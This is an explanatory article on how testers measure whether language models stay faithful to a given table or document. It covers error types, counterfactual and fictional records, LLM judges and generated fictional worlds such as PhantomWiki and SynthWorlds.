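# Testing whether generated text stays faithful to a described world

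## Faithfulness to a described world

A faithfulness test measures whether a language model writes text that agrees with a description of a world it has been given. The tester gives the model the description, asks for a text such as a summary or an encyclopaedia entry, and compares the two. This *source description* can be a table with a few rows or a document as long as a novel, and the world in it is often made up. *Faithfulness* is the text's agreement with the source description, whether or not the description matches reality. This makes checking fairly easy by the standards of the field, since the tester only has to compare each sentence with the source description.

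Take Harrowmere, an invented town with eight recorded facts:

| Property | Value |
|---|---|
| founded | 812 |
| population | 4,300 |
| ruler | Ysolt Venn |
| ruler since | 1041 |
| main trade | salt |
| stands on | River Ade |
| town walls | none |
| patron god | Orrin |

Each row is a *fact triple*, a fact in the form of a subject, a property and a value. The top row in full is "Harrowmere, founded, 812". A model receives the record and writes:

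> Harrowmere, a salt-trading town of 4,300 on the River Ade, was founded in 821 and is ruled by the widow Ysolt Venn.

The population, the trade, the river and the ruler's name match the record. The model changed the founding date from 812 to 821 and added "widow", although the record contains nothing about Ysolt Venn's marriages. The sentence also omits that she has ruled since 1041, that the town has no walls and that its patron god is Orrin.

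### When the source is wrong

*Factuality* is the agreement of a text with the real world. It differs from faithfulness when the source description contains something false. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine models sets of fact triples about Czech and Slovak subjects, some accurate and some with names and values swapped. They told the models to use only the triples and keep every value exactly. One of the swapped triples dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but Llama 4 Scout, a model from Meta, wrote 1620. That is the correct year, but it counts as an error in a faithfulness test. This date came from the model's *parametric knowledge*, which is what a model learned in training and can state without a source.

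We may want a model to repeat a false date from its source because many jobs consist of reporting what a source contains. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that extracts information from clinical notes. It should keep the symptoms as the patient reported them, even where they conflict with medical knowledge. If the software changes them without flagging it, the doctor has no way of knowing.

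How often models do this seems to depend on the material. Zahraei and colleagues wrote 940 pairs of documents, identical except that one version made a claim the models agree with and the other made a conflicting claim, and asked models to summarize them. Every model they tested summarized the conflicting version faithfully less often, by between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points. Kochelka and colleagues found a much smaller effect. Altering the triples lowered the models' scores by about 0.05 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The two studies used different models and scoring, so the comparison is loose. But the documents in the first study included health misinformation and social bias, on which developers train models to intervene, while the second used bare facts about local history and culture. Models are probably much less likely to rewrite a false date in a table than a false claim about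 a vaccine.

A text can also be true but unfaithful when nothing is wrong with the source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) describes a news article about the London mayoral election that never mentions the year. One model's summary gave the year as 2016, which was correct.

### Contradictions, unsupported additions and omissions

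The Harrowmere sentence has all three kinds of error a tester looks for. The date 821 is a *contradiction*, a statement that conflicts with the source description. "Widow" is an *unsupported addition*, a statement that the description neither supports nor contradicts. The missing reign, walls and god are *omissions*, facts the text should have conveyed but did not.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) express the difference between contradictions and additions in symbols in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. *R* is the source, which in their case is a set of reference answers to a question, and *c* is a *claim*, one short statement taken from the generated text.

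- *R* ⊨ *c* means that *R* provides enough evidence for *c*. The claim has support.
- *R* ⊨ ¬*c* means that *R* conflicts with *c*. The claim is a contradiction.
- If neither holds, the claim is an unsupported addition.

Under their strict criterion, a text is unfaithful if *R* ⊨ *c* fails for even one claim, so either 821 or "widow" would be enough to make the Harrowmere sentence unfaithful. Whether a claim is true in the real world is a separate question. The 2016 in the election summary was true but still an unsupported addition, as a wrong year would have been. The question doesn't arise for Harrowmere because the town doesn't exist.

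These symbols can't be used to mark omissions, because they apply only to claims that are in the text. Research on turning tables into prose uses a fuller standard. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, count a text as correct if it mentions "all and only" the facts in the input, which rules out omissions as well as contradictions and unsupported additions. In their example, the input facts are that Blue Spice is a pub and that it is by the riverside. The generated sentence invites readers to bring their kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area. It omits the fact that Blue Spice is a pub and adds an unsupported suggestion to bring kids.

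Testers can fairly require a text to include every fact only if the task was to convey everything. Where the model has to choose what to include, as in most summaries, Dušek and Kasner recommend that testers either ignore omissions or state in advance which facts the text must contain. The three omissions in the Harrowmere sentence are therefore errors if the tester asked for the whole record in prose, but they may be good editing if the task was to write a one-line introduction to the town.

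Much of the literature uses the older terms *intrinsic* and *extrinsic hallucination*, whose meanings have shifted. The most common definitions come from *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022). An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one can be neither supported nor contradicted from it. For example, if an article gives 2019 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved and the summary gives 2021, the hallucination is intrinsic. These definitions match contradiction and unsupported addition exactly.

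Two years earlier, Maynez and colleagues had instead separated intrinsic from extrinsic errors by where the model got its material. One of their summaries called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". The article mentioned Khan and a mayor of London but did not confirm that Khan had ever held the office. They classed the error as intrinsic because the model had built it from pieces of the article. By Ji and colleagues' later definition, it looks more like an extrinsic error. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) changed the definitions again. Intrinsic now covers anything inconsistent with the input, including statements the input merely fails to support, and extrinsic means inconsistent with the model's training data. "Widow" is plainly extrinsic by Ji and colleagues' definition but fits Bang and colleagues' definition of intrinsic. A reported rate of "extrinsic hallucination" is therefore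 hard to interpret without knowing which definition the testers used. Neither term has ever included omissions.

### The reference world, the view and the conflict policy

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2026) opens with a puzzle about a model that reads a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. Liu, Gangal and colleagues expect a researcher who works on summaries to call this a hallucination and one who works on general question answering to disagree. They consider both researchers right by their own standards, because the two have made different choices about three things that most tests leave unstated.

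**The reference world** is the full set of facts that the tester treats as true. Formally, it is a triple *W* = (*S*, *H*, *R*), where *S* is the set of possible states of the world, *H* is the set of possible histories of the interaction (instructions, earlier dialogue), and *R* is the set of rules for which combinations are allowed. (This *R* is unrelated to the *R* of Valjakka and colleagues.) For a summary of an article about a company's earnings, the reference world is the set of facts in the article, with the rule that the article is complete and authoritative. If revenue in the article is $2.1 billion against an expected $2.3 billion, a summary in which the company "exceeded" expectations is false, and the tester doesn't need to check the company's accounts.

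**The view function**, *V*(*W*, *x*), gives the part of the reference world that the model can see when it gets the input *x*. This part may be empty, as when a model is asked without any documents who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. If the model names Haruki Murakami, it is still wrong, because the reference world includes the prize records even when the model can't see them, and Jon Fosse won. In the simplest faithfulness test, the model sees the whole reference world. A tester could also hide part of it, such as the row that lists Harrowmere's patron god. If the model then made up a god, it would contradict the reference world but not anything it had seen.

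**The conflict policy**, *P*, specifies which source takes precedence when two disagree. The two researchers disagree about Sherlock Holmes because they differ on this policy. The model's answer is wrong if the passage takes precedence over general knowledge, and fine if the order is reversed. The policy also matters in the Battle of White Mountain example, where the instruction to keep every value gave the triple precedence.

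A truth function *T*(*x*, *c*) labels each claim true, false or unknown. A text hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model is given a document that describes Freedonia as a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film, with no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt and that two million people live in the country. Liu and colleagues label the claim about the capital false and the claim about the population unknown.

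By the same reasoning, 821 is false and "widow" is unknown. Under this definition, "widow" alone would not make the Harrowmere sentence a hallucination, but it would under the strict criterion of Valjakka and colleagues. Testers disagree about such statements, and the formalism does not resolve the disagreement. It also does not account for omissions, so a model that wrote only "Harrowmere is on a river" would pass.

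Liu and colleagues concede that the test's designer still has to decide a good deal, including how to split a text into claims without turning "X is likely true" into "X is true". A bigger difficulty is that nobody has a complete reference world for open questions about reality, only a bounded stand-in such as a dated copy of Wikipedia. An invented world avoids this problem because its creator can write down all of it. A program can then work out the correct labels, which is how Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) label answers about game boards and computer file systems in *HalluWorld*.

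### Why testers invent worlds

Completeness is one reason to invent a world. The more common reason is that a correct statement about a real subject is weak evidence that the model used the text or data it was given. If a table has the right date for a famous battle and the model writes that date, the tester cannot tell whether it came from the table or from the model's training data.

Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, measured how much a model's memory can contribute to its answers. They used a large network of facts from Wikidata, a public database, to produce two sets of documents with the same sentences and structure. One set used the real names. In the other, Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent and Toronto became Metrovale, so the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. They then asked models 1,200 questions without showing them the documents. Each question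 required combining several facts. On the real names, models scored about 20 out of 100 on F1, a measure of how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. On the invented names, they scored close to zero. When given the relevant documents, the models did at least as well on the invented names as on the real ones, which suggests that strange names do not in themselves make reading much harder.

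Models can answer questions about real subjects from memory, even when a test is designed to prevent it. MuSiQue, a question set from 2021, was designed to be unanswerable without the accompanying texts, but Gu and colleagues cite a result of over 26% F1 for a later model that had no texts. Some developers now filter out questions that models can answer this way. For *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents reason over long material, the developers gave all 1,604 questions to three models without the case files and removed the 190 (11.8%) that at least two of the models answered correctly.

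*Contamination*, the presence of test material in a model's training data, makes the problem worse. Ni, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 283 benchmarks in *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* and named contamination as a cause of inflated scores. Outside testers usually cannot check for it, because developers often do not disclose their training data and a high score on a contaminated test looks the same as one from careful reading. Invented worlds help here too, but only while they stay out of the training data, which is why Gu and colleagues automated the whole process so that anyone can easily generate a new one.

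Inventing the names does not remove all the knowledge a model can draw on. Gu and colleagues distinguish knowledge about particular named things from general knowledge, such as that hospitals have doctors, and they deliberately leave the general kind intact. A model trained on nothing about Harrowmere may still have learned that old towns tend to have walls. The row "town walls, none" is useful because a model that follows that general pattern instead of the record will get it wrong.

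### Tables and long documents

Tables are well suited to testing faithfulness because their facts are already separated. Testers can agree on how many facts there are, and an omission is a row missing from the text. Testers can also easily change one value and leave the rest alone. Dušek and Kasner could turn any row into a checkable sentence with a single template, "The *property* of *subject* is *value*".

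But tables are terse, and putting them into prose takes some interpretation. In the restaurant data that Dušek and Kasner used, systems wrote "cheap" for a price range under £20 and "adult-only" for a place listed as not family-friendly. Their automatic check marked both as errors, which they attributed to difficulty in interpreting the values. Such tables also have no place to record who claimed something or how sure they were. A document can present a finding as confirmed, suspected or alleged, and a summary can be wrong just because it changes that status. Zahraei and colleagues count it as a failure when "confirmed" in the source becomes "claims" in the summary.

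Long documents are also closer to what people give to models. A fact may be spread over several chapters, or follow from two passages without appearing in either, and Maynez and colleagues rightly do not count a statement as a hallucination if a reader could infer it from the document. But nobody has a list of the facts in a long document. A checker can show that "widow" is unsupported in the Harrowmere record by reading eight rows, but in a novel would have to search the whole book for a dead husband, including one whom the author only hints at.

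Some testers partly achieve both by generating the documents from the facts. Gu and colleagues generated about 1.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text this way, from 161,000 facts.

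## Preparing a table and its altered and invented versions

A language model reads text, so a tester has to write a table out as a string of characters before the model can use it. Harrowmere's founding date looks like this in three common formats:

| Format | Input |
|---|---|
| CSV | `Harrowmere,founded,812` |
| JSON | `{"Harrowmere": {"founded": "812"}}` |
| Markdown | `Harrowmere` on one line, `- founded: 812` on the next |

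The conversion can change the data. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) put roughly 40,000 sets of facts into all three formats. A comma starts a new column in CSV, so "Abilene, Texas" became "Abilene; Texas". A model that copies the semicolon matches its input but writes bad English. In *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*, Axelsson and Skantze (2023) found that ChatGPT tended to copy the underscores in names such as "Abilene_Texas", so they replaced the underscores with spaces. In *Exploring the impact of data representation on neural data-to-text generation*, Howcroft, Watson and colleagues (2024) call the effect of input format on text quality relatively under-explored. A tester who compares several models should at least give them all the same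 format.

### What to settle first

**Property names can be unclear.** If a record contains "Anna, mother, Berta", either woman could be the mother. In a pilot test, both ChatGPT and the human checkers often got the direction wrong, so Axelsson and Skantze changed "Mother" to "Has mother" and "Child" to "Has child". Without the change, they would have blamed the model for a fault in the table. In *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation and Summarization*, Mille, Sedoc and colleagues (2024) drafted definitions of 211 properties for the people who wrote their example texts. Kochelka and colleagues included a few definitions in the instructions for their automatic checker, such as that "X, broadcastedBy, Y" means Y broadcast X. The models that wrote the texts got no such definitions, only the order of subject, property and value. It seems fairer to give the models and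 the checker the same definitions.

**Units and missing cells.** If Harrowmere had a row "area, 12", a model would have to guess the unit, as in "12 square kilometres", or write something useless like "an area of 12". The tester can avoid this by putting the unit in the value. Harrowmere's "town walls, none" means that the town has no walls, but a blank cell could mean either that or that nobody recorded whether it has any. The tester can write "unknown" in the cell or delete the row, and should do the same throughout.

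**Derived values.** Harrowmere's founding date is 812 and Ysolt Venn's reign began in 1041, so a model could correctly write that she came to power 229 years after the founding. It could not work out how long she has ruled, because the record has no current date. Axelsson and Skantze's instructions to ChatGPT also left out the date, so they did not count a wrong past or present tense as an error.

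Some tests ask models to derive statements from a table. In *FreshTab*, Onderková, Plátek and colleagues (2025) had models write observations about Wikipedia tables using operations such as counting, comparing and finding the largest value. One model wrote that Myanmar had the second-highest number of missing persons after an earthquake, "equal to the total across all countries affected". The model had probably ranked the total row as a country. Another model wrote that a film had won the most awards at a festival, but the table listed only that film's awards. A tester who allows rankings therefore has to label totals and state what the table covers.

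Kochelka and colleagues took the opposite approach and told models not to infer anything. This rule is easier to check, but it can be harsh. One record gave a man's field as neurology, and a model wrote that he was a neurologist. An automatic checker marked this as an error, since someone can work in neurology without being a neurologist. Many human editors would not apply such a strict standard. Either policy is defensible if the model's instructions state it.

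**Completeness.** Kochelka and colleagues also required models to convey every fact, which is reasonable for records of one to nine triples. This requirement makes less sense for the weather data that Song and colleagues used, where one record averages about 3,300 tokens and the task is to write a forecast. But if omissions aren't penalized, a model can reduce its errors by writing less or by sticking to easy facts. Song and colleagues therefore measured both how much content each text covered and how many errors it contained.

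### Collecting fresh records

One defence against contamination is to use data that did not exist when the model was trained. *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* (Kasner and Dušek, 2024) introduced Quintd, a tool that downloads new records from public data services. The first collection covered weather, ice hockey games, phone specifications, health statistics and general facts. Nobody had written reference texts for these records, so human annotators and a checker based on GPT-4 compared the generated texts with the data directly. Both found at least one error in meaning in more than 80% of the texts from three open models of the time, Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr. The method remains more useful than the 80% figure, because those models are now well out of date and a long text is more likely than a short one to contain at least one error.

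When Song and colleagues ran newer models on the same collection two years later, some of the data could already have entered the models' training. To reduce this risk, Onderková and colleagues automatically gather a new set of tables every month from Wikipedia pages that are new or describe recent events. Older content can still get in, since they found that one "new" page was a translation of an older article.

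They also tested whether fresh tables are harder, by comparing 100 tables from February to May 2025 with an older set that had the same mix of topics. A standard automatic metric generally gave lower scores on the new tables, but human annotators found fewer errors there. The models made simpler statements about the new tables, such as "France is in qualifying group D", and simple statements are easier to get right, so the lower error count doesn't prove that contamination was harmless.

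A fresh record is normally true, so a tester has to change the facts to see what a model does when the source contradicts something it has learned. Onderková and colleagues prefer fresh data because altered records are unrealistic and can leak into training data once someone publishes them, and both objections are fair.

### True, swapped and invented values

Axelsson and Skantze's method keeps the properties of a record and changes what fills them. It produces three versions of every record:

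1. They drew seven connected facts about a person from Wikidata, using a hand-picked list of 184 properties. This is the factual version, although Wikidata itself contains some mistakes.
2. For the *counterfactual version*, they replaced names and values at random with real ones of the same type, so a person replaced a person and a date replaced a date.
3. For the *fictional version*, they asked GPT-3 to invent names of each type, on the pretext that they were for a short story.

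Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*, give a one-fact example from the GEM competition, which used this design:

| Version | Subject | Property | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Barack Obama | birth year | 1961 |
| Counterfactual | Lady Gaga | birth year | 1961 |
| Fictional | Wonyer Lator | birth year | 4397 |

A model may already know the fact in the factual version. The counterfactual version contradicts what a model is likely to know, because Lady Gaga was born in 1986. In the fictional version, the model has nothing to remember. If models do worse on the fictional version than on the factual one, memory probably helped them on the factual one. If they do even worse on the counterfactual version, that would suggest memory also caused errors there.

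Axelsson and Skantze made 70 records in each version and had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) turn them into prose. They first tried paying crowdworkers to check whether each fact was in the text, but the workers agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict. So the two of them checked all 1,470 facts themselves:

| Version | Conveyed | Omitted | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 471 | 2 | 17 |
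| Counterfactual | 470 | 8 | 12 |
| Fictional | 468 | 13 | 9 |

ChatGPT made a similar number of errors on all three versions (19, 20 and 22), but the kind of error differed between true and invented facts. It omitted invented facts more often than true ones. Its errors on true facts were mostly contradictions, while more than half of those on invented facts were omissions. Both differences were statistically significant, though they rest on only 41 errors. The difference in contradictions alone, 17 for true facts and 9 for invented ones, was not significant. The counterfactual version did not differ significantly from either of the others.

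Unsupported additions were also about equally common, appearing in 12 of the 70 factual texts, 10 of the 70 counterfactual texts and 9 of the 70 fictional texts. A common addition was that the subject was "survived by" a spouse, child or parent when the record didn't say who had died first. So this experiment gives little reason to think that false facts made ChatGPT less faithful overall.

### When swapping makes nonsense

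Random swaps can produce records that are impossible as well as false. If a tester swaps birth and death dates separately, some records will show a person dying before they were born. Axelsson and Skantze reduced this problem by sorting the new dates so that the earliest date in the original record corresponded to the earliest in the altered one. Sorting did not fix dates inside names, so one of their counterfactual records has a person born in 1975 taking part in a sporting event whose name includes the year 1970.

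Swaps can also be offensive. An early version of their data contained statements about people connected to the Holocaust that a reader could have taken for Holocaust denial, so they had to regenerate the data.

Broad types also cause problems. Kochelka and colleagues used types such as "personal name" and "place", and their instructions to the automatic checker include some of the results. In one, a woman named Kateřina is the brother of Saint Wenceslas. In another, the northernmost national park in the Czech Republic is named "the main railway station ...".

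In *OSU CompLing at the GEM'24 Data-to-Text task*, Allen, Lewis and colleagues (2024) gave each property a single type wherever it appeared. "Creator" can apply to a dish or to a comic-book character, so some of their swapped records combined one fact about food with others about a show.

This matters because a model may do badly on such records for reasons unrelated to its memory. ChatGPT wrote that one subject's paintings were in a gallery "despite" the subject being a pharaoh, and Axelsson and Skantze counted the "despite" as an unsupported addition. The odd combination probably prompted the word, and the model might have added it for an invented pharaoh too.

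It is unclear how much the oddity of a record lowers scores. Allen and colleagues expected their muddled records to produce clumsier text, but their GPT-4 checker did not rate those texts noticeably differently.

The fictional version is only a partial control for oddity, since it can be strange in its own way. A birth year of 4397 is an example. A better test would include small, plausible changes, such as moving Obama's birth from 1961 to 1963. That contradicts what the model knows without making the record absurd. A tester could also put impossible dates into an invented record, which would be odd without contradicting anything the model has learned. (Renaming everything consistently, as in SynthWorlds, avoids most of the absurdity but also removes the contradiction.)

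### Czech and Slovak facts

Kochelka and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. They started from questions that native speakers had written about local Czech and Slovak topics, because they expected models to know less about these than about world-famous subjects. One language model turned each question and its answer into fact triples, and another labelled the type of each name and value. The researchers then built the counterfactual and fictional versions much as Axelsson and Skantze had.

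This gave 2,847 inputs, of which 1,023 were factual, 912 counterfactual and 912 fictional. Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, described each input in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a related language with about 25,000 speakers. The resulting 102,492 texts were too many to check by hand, so the researchers used an *LLM judge*, a large language model prompted to rate another model's text or mark errors in it. The main judge, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored faithfulness from 1 to 5.

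For the 912 records that exist in all three versions, the average scores were:

| Models | Factual | Fictional | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (2 models) | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Medium (4 models) | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Small (3 models) | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| All | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4.44 |

Before rounding, counterfactual records lowered the score by 0.049 points and fictional ones by 0.030. These differences are statistically reliable but tiny. Well over half of the counterfactual drop also occurs with invented names, where there is no remembered fact to contradict, so a clash with memory could explain only about 0.02 points.

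Even this penalty may be partly due to odd records. The same judge also scored how natural the texts sounded, and the counterfactual penalty was slightly larger on that measure, at 0.071. If models were mainly replacing false facts with true ones, faithfulness scores should fall more than naturalness scores.

Model size and language mattered much more. In Upper Sorbian, the small models averaged 1.43 because they often failed to write in the language, while the large ones averaged 4.85. Scores also fell as records got longer, from 4.53 for a single fact to 4.36 for four or more. A tester who compares versions should therefore keep the number of facts the same, as this design does.

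One objection to using obscure facts is that a false date can clash with a model's memory only if the model knows the right one. Kochelka and colleagues tested for this knowledge by asking each model to guess whether an input was factual, counterfactual or fictional. The best, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, was right 54% of the time. The small models scored between 33% and 36%, about what random guessing would give. Many of the supposed clashes therefore probably never happened, and the small penalty may be weak evidence of how models treat false claims on subjects they know well.

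The researchers then grouped the scores by whether the models had guessed that an input was factual or counterfactual. The large models still showed almost no difference, averaging 4.94 on inputs they labelled factual and 4.92 on those they labelled counterfactual, though scores this close to 5 leave little room for one. The medium models scored slightly higher on inputs they labelled counterfactual, 4.80 against 4.72. This is probably an artefact of pooling, because Gemma 4 E4B, the weakest medium model, labelled 92% of its inputs factual and so lowered the average for inputs with that label.

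Only the small models showed a large gap, 3.88 against 3.44. But their guesses were close to random, and the types of error suggest another cause. The table below shows the percentage of texts with each kind of error, including those from a second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro. "Unsupported information" here includes true facts that a model put in place of false ones.

| Models | Model's guess | Wrong language or copied triples (Kimi) | Unsupported information (Kimi) | Unsupported information (DeepSeek) |
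|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | factual | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| Large | fictional | 0.6 | 0.6 | 7.0 |
| Large | counterfactual | 0.8 | 0.7 | 10.7 |
| Medium | factual | 4.9 | 1.3 | 6.9 |
| Medium | fictional | 1.7 | 2.4 | 9.1 |
| Medium | counterfactual | 2.2 | 2.2 | 15.2 |
| Small | factual | 20.6 | 3.6 | 13.0 |
| Small | fictional | 23.7 | 12.8 | 15.7 |
| Small | counterfactual | 34.6 | 7.2 | 15.9 |

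For the small models, the biggest difference between "factual" and "counterfactual" is how often they fail to write a sentence in the right language. These failures have little to do with whether a fact is true. By Kimi's count, small models also left out facts in 7% to 10% of their texts, compared with at most 0.5% for the large models.

Some errors look like memory overriding the source. The clearest example is Llama 4 Scout changing the date of the Battle of White Mountain from 2013 to 1620. The same model rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because it was before his birth, but this example is less clear because the date is impossible as well as false. Tiny Aya, one of the small models, was given a record with "PIENAP" as the short name of Austria and wrote instead that Austria is a country in the heart of Europe. These cases show that the problem exists,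 but the averages suggest it was rare in this material.

More explicit instructions didn't help. In a second run, the researchers applied the conflict policy from the previous section by telling models to treat every triple as authoritative, even if it seemed false, and not to correct it. The average score fell by 0.012, and nearly half of the texts were identical to those from the first run. The score for Llama 4 Scout, the model with the clearest corrections, fell by 0.188. The original instructions were already strict, so perhaps there was little room for improvement.

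### Two judges, two effect sizes

When DeepSeek V4 Pro scored the same texts, the counterfactual penalty was 0.177, more than three times Kimi's figure. A researcher who used only DeepSeek could have reported a clear conflict between source and memory. The table above shows the same disagreement for the large models' texts on inputs those models had guessed were counterfactual. DeepSeek found unsupported information in 10.7% of these texts, and Kimi found it in 0.7%.

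To decide which judge to trust, the researchers scored 540 texts themselves and used them to improve the judge's instructions, working with DeepSeek. They then scored another 108 texts that had played no part in this. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, with large disagreements counting for more than small ones. Kimi scored 0.712 on the first set and 0.711 on the second. DeepSeek fell from 0.555 to 0.350, even though the researchers had tuned the instructions on its own output. On the new texts, Kimi gave exactly the human score 71% of the time and DeepSeek 48%. (Claude Opus 5 had the highest kappa on both sets but was too expensive to run on everything.)

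DeepSeek may have marked sentences down because they were false in the real world, as older checkers have done. When Allen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether texts matched their triples, it rejected "Chicago is part of Linn County, Oregon", which matched its triple exactly, on the grounds that Chicago is in Illinois. On English texts, its judgements agreed with a human annotator's 80% of the time for counterfactual records and 90% for the other two versions. There were only 99 texts in all, so that gap is a handful of cases.

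The evidence for DeepSeek is mixed. When Kochelka and colleagues told it which version each input came from, its scores for counterfactual texts rose by 0.25 and those for factual texts stayed flat. It seems to have been penalizing counterfactual texts and then compensating once it was told the version. But its agreement with the human scores got worse, so the compensation was not accurate. When they asked it to identify the version itself, it called 45% of the counterfactual sentences factual, so its lower scores were not simply the result of spotting falsehoods. Kimi's scores barely changed when it was told the version, by no more than they might between two identical runs.

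However, Kimi scored all three versions higher than the human annotators did, by 0.35 points on factual texts, 0.25 on fictional ones and 0.16 on counterfactual ones. It therefore favoured factual over counterfactual texts by 0.19 points, about four times the 0.049-point penalty the researchers were trying to measure. A bias of that size could easily produce the whole penalty. Subtracting the bias from the penalty would not show that models are more faithful to false records, though, because the human-scored sample deliberately included many poor texts, on which judges and humans have more room to disagree. Kochelka and colleagues conclude that the effect is small and that they cannot cleanly separate it from the judge's bias or from the general difficulty of writing up strange inputs.

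## Producing long documents from a known set of facts

A table is easy to check but short. To get a long document that is nearly as easy to check, a tester can settle the facts first and write the prose afterwards:

1. Create a store of facts that do not conflict with one another.
2. Render the store as documents for the model to read.
3. Keep the store hidden and use it as the answer key.

The first step gets harder as the world grows, because facts depend on one another. *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of moving Mozart's birth to 2025. Beethoven's article would have to change too, because it may mention that the two met in 1787. If Harrowmere had a second page about Ysolt Venn, her birth would have to come before 1041, when her reign began. A tester can prevent such conflicts by generating facts under strict rules, or by borrowing the structure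 of a real database and changing the names.

### Templates and language models

The simplest way to turn a store of facts into text is to fill in templates, which are sentences with gaps. They produce text like "The ruler of Harrowmere is Ysolt Venn. The main trade of Harrowmere is salt." Such text is exact but monotonous, and few real documents read like it. A language model might instead write that Harrowmere "grew rich on salt and has been under Ysolt Venn since 1041". That sounds more natural, but nothing in the record shows that the town is rich.

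If the writing model makes an error in rendering, the answer key no longer matches the document. For example, if it puts 1014 where the store has 1041, a model under test that faithfully copies 1014 will lose a point for an error it did not make.

A tester can look for each stored fact in the rendered document, which catches omissions and contradictions. The tester can also check that a stored fact supports each statement in the document, which catches unsupported additions such as "rich". The first check is easier because the store is already a list of facts. If a fact is missing from the document, the tester can render the page again or drop that fact from the answer key.

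### Family trees and short articles

PhantomWiki uses templates throughout. It is a program that generates a new world of fictional people on demand, with one short article about each.

The program builds family trees by repeatedly picking a person and adding a parent or child, within limits such as a maximum number of children. It makes each pair of people friends with a fixed probability. It then gives each person a name, a birth date that fits the family tree, one of over 300 jobs and one of over 600 hobbies. The articles average about 160 tokens and consist of sentences like "The hobby of David is birdwatching."

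Gong and colleagues tried using the language model Llama-3.3-70B to write the articles. They found factual errors in them and could not guarantee correct articles without extra cost and outside checking, so they went back to templates.

The questions come from a grammar, a set of rules for building sentences:

- *S* → Who is *R*?
- *R* → the [relation] of *R′*
- *R′* → *R*, or a name

Since *R* can contain another *R*, the same three rules produce both "Who is the friend of David?" and "Who is the nephew of the friend of the brother of David?" Other rules cover jobs, hobbies and counts, such as how many brothers David has.

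For every question, the program also writes a query in Prolog, a programming language that works out what follows from a set of facts and rules. One rule defines a nephew:

`nephew(X, Y) :- sibling(X, A), son(A, Y)`

This means that Y is a nephew of X if X has a sibling A and A has a son Y. To find the nephews of the friends of anyone who watches birds, the query is:

`?- nephew(X2, Y), friend(X1, X2), hobby(X1, "birdwatching")`

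Prolog returns every person who fits. The list is reliable because the store is complete.

The articles mention only close relations, so the number of reasoning steps in a question is known in advance. "Nephew" takes two steps and "second cousin" takes five.

Gong and colleagues asked four models 500 questions about each world. They tried putting all the articles in the prompt, searching once for the four most relevant, and letting the model search repeatedly as it reasoned. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for two of the models when the prompt included worked examples. F1 measures how well a model's list of answers matches the correct list.

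| People in the world | Model | All articles | One search | Repeated searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | GPT-4o | 50.7 | 14.1 | 38.7 |
| 50 | Llama-3.3-70B | 48.4 | 20.0 | 35.8 |
| 500 | GPT-4o | 41.0 | 7.3 | 37.4 |
| 500 | Llama-3.3-70B | 26.0 | 11.5 | 35.6 |
| 5,000 | GPT-4o | too long | 7.0 | 36.9 |
| 5,000 | Llama-3.3-70B | too long | 8.7 | 30.9 |

As worlds grew larger, scores fell most when the model had to read everything at once. They fell much less when it searched repeatedly, although one of the other models, DeepSeek-R1-32B, used the search tools poorly and scored about 5 or less at every size.

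The number of reasoning steps mattered even more. In worlds of 50 people, models answered almost all the easiest questions correctly if they had all the articles or could search repeatedly. Scores fell as questions required more steps, reaching nearly zero at about 15 steps with all the articles and at five steps with a single search. A single search does badly because a question about the nephew of David's friend, for example, does not name the friend, so the search cannot find the friend's article.

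These models are old, and current ones would probably score much higher. The low scores are also weak evidence of unfaithfulness, because a model that reports single facts almost perfectly but fails at long chains has trouble with searching or reasoning, and may still accurately describe what it has read. The generator is the more lasting contribution. It can produce a world of 100,000 people, with questions, in about six minutes on eight processor cores, so a tester can use a new world every time.

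### The same facts under two sets of names

Gu and colleagues had language models write the text of SynthWorlds, the paired collections of documents with real and invented names. Much of their method serves to prevent errors.

They started from a January 2025 copy of Wikidata. Beginning with the subjects of popular Wikipedia pages, they repeatedly added neighbouring people, places and things, and then kept a densely connected core in which everything had links to at least 19 others. Wikidata has far more facts of some kinds than others, so they adjusted the chance of following each relation *r* from a given subject *v*:

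*P*(*r* | *v*) = *n<sub>r</sub>*<sup>α</sup> / Σ<sub>k</sub> *n<sub>k</sub>*<sup>α</sup>

Here *n<sub>r</sub>* is the number of available facts about *v* that use the relation *r*. If α is 1, a relation's probability is proportional to its number of facts, and if α is 0, all relations are equally likely. Gu and colleagues used 0.4, so a relation with 32 facts was four times as likely as a relation with one fact, instead of 32 times.

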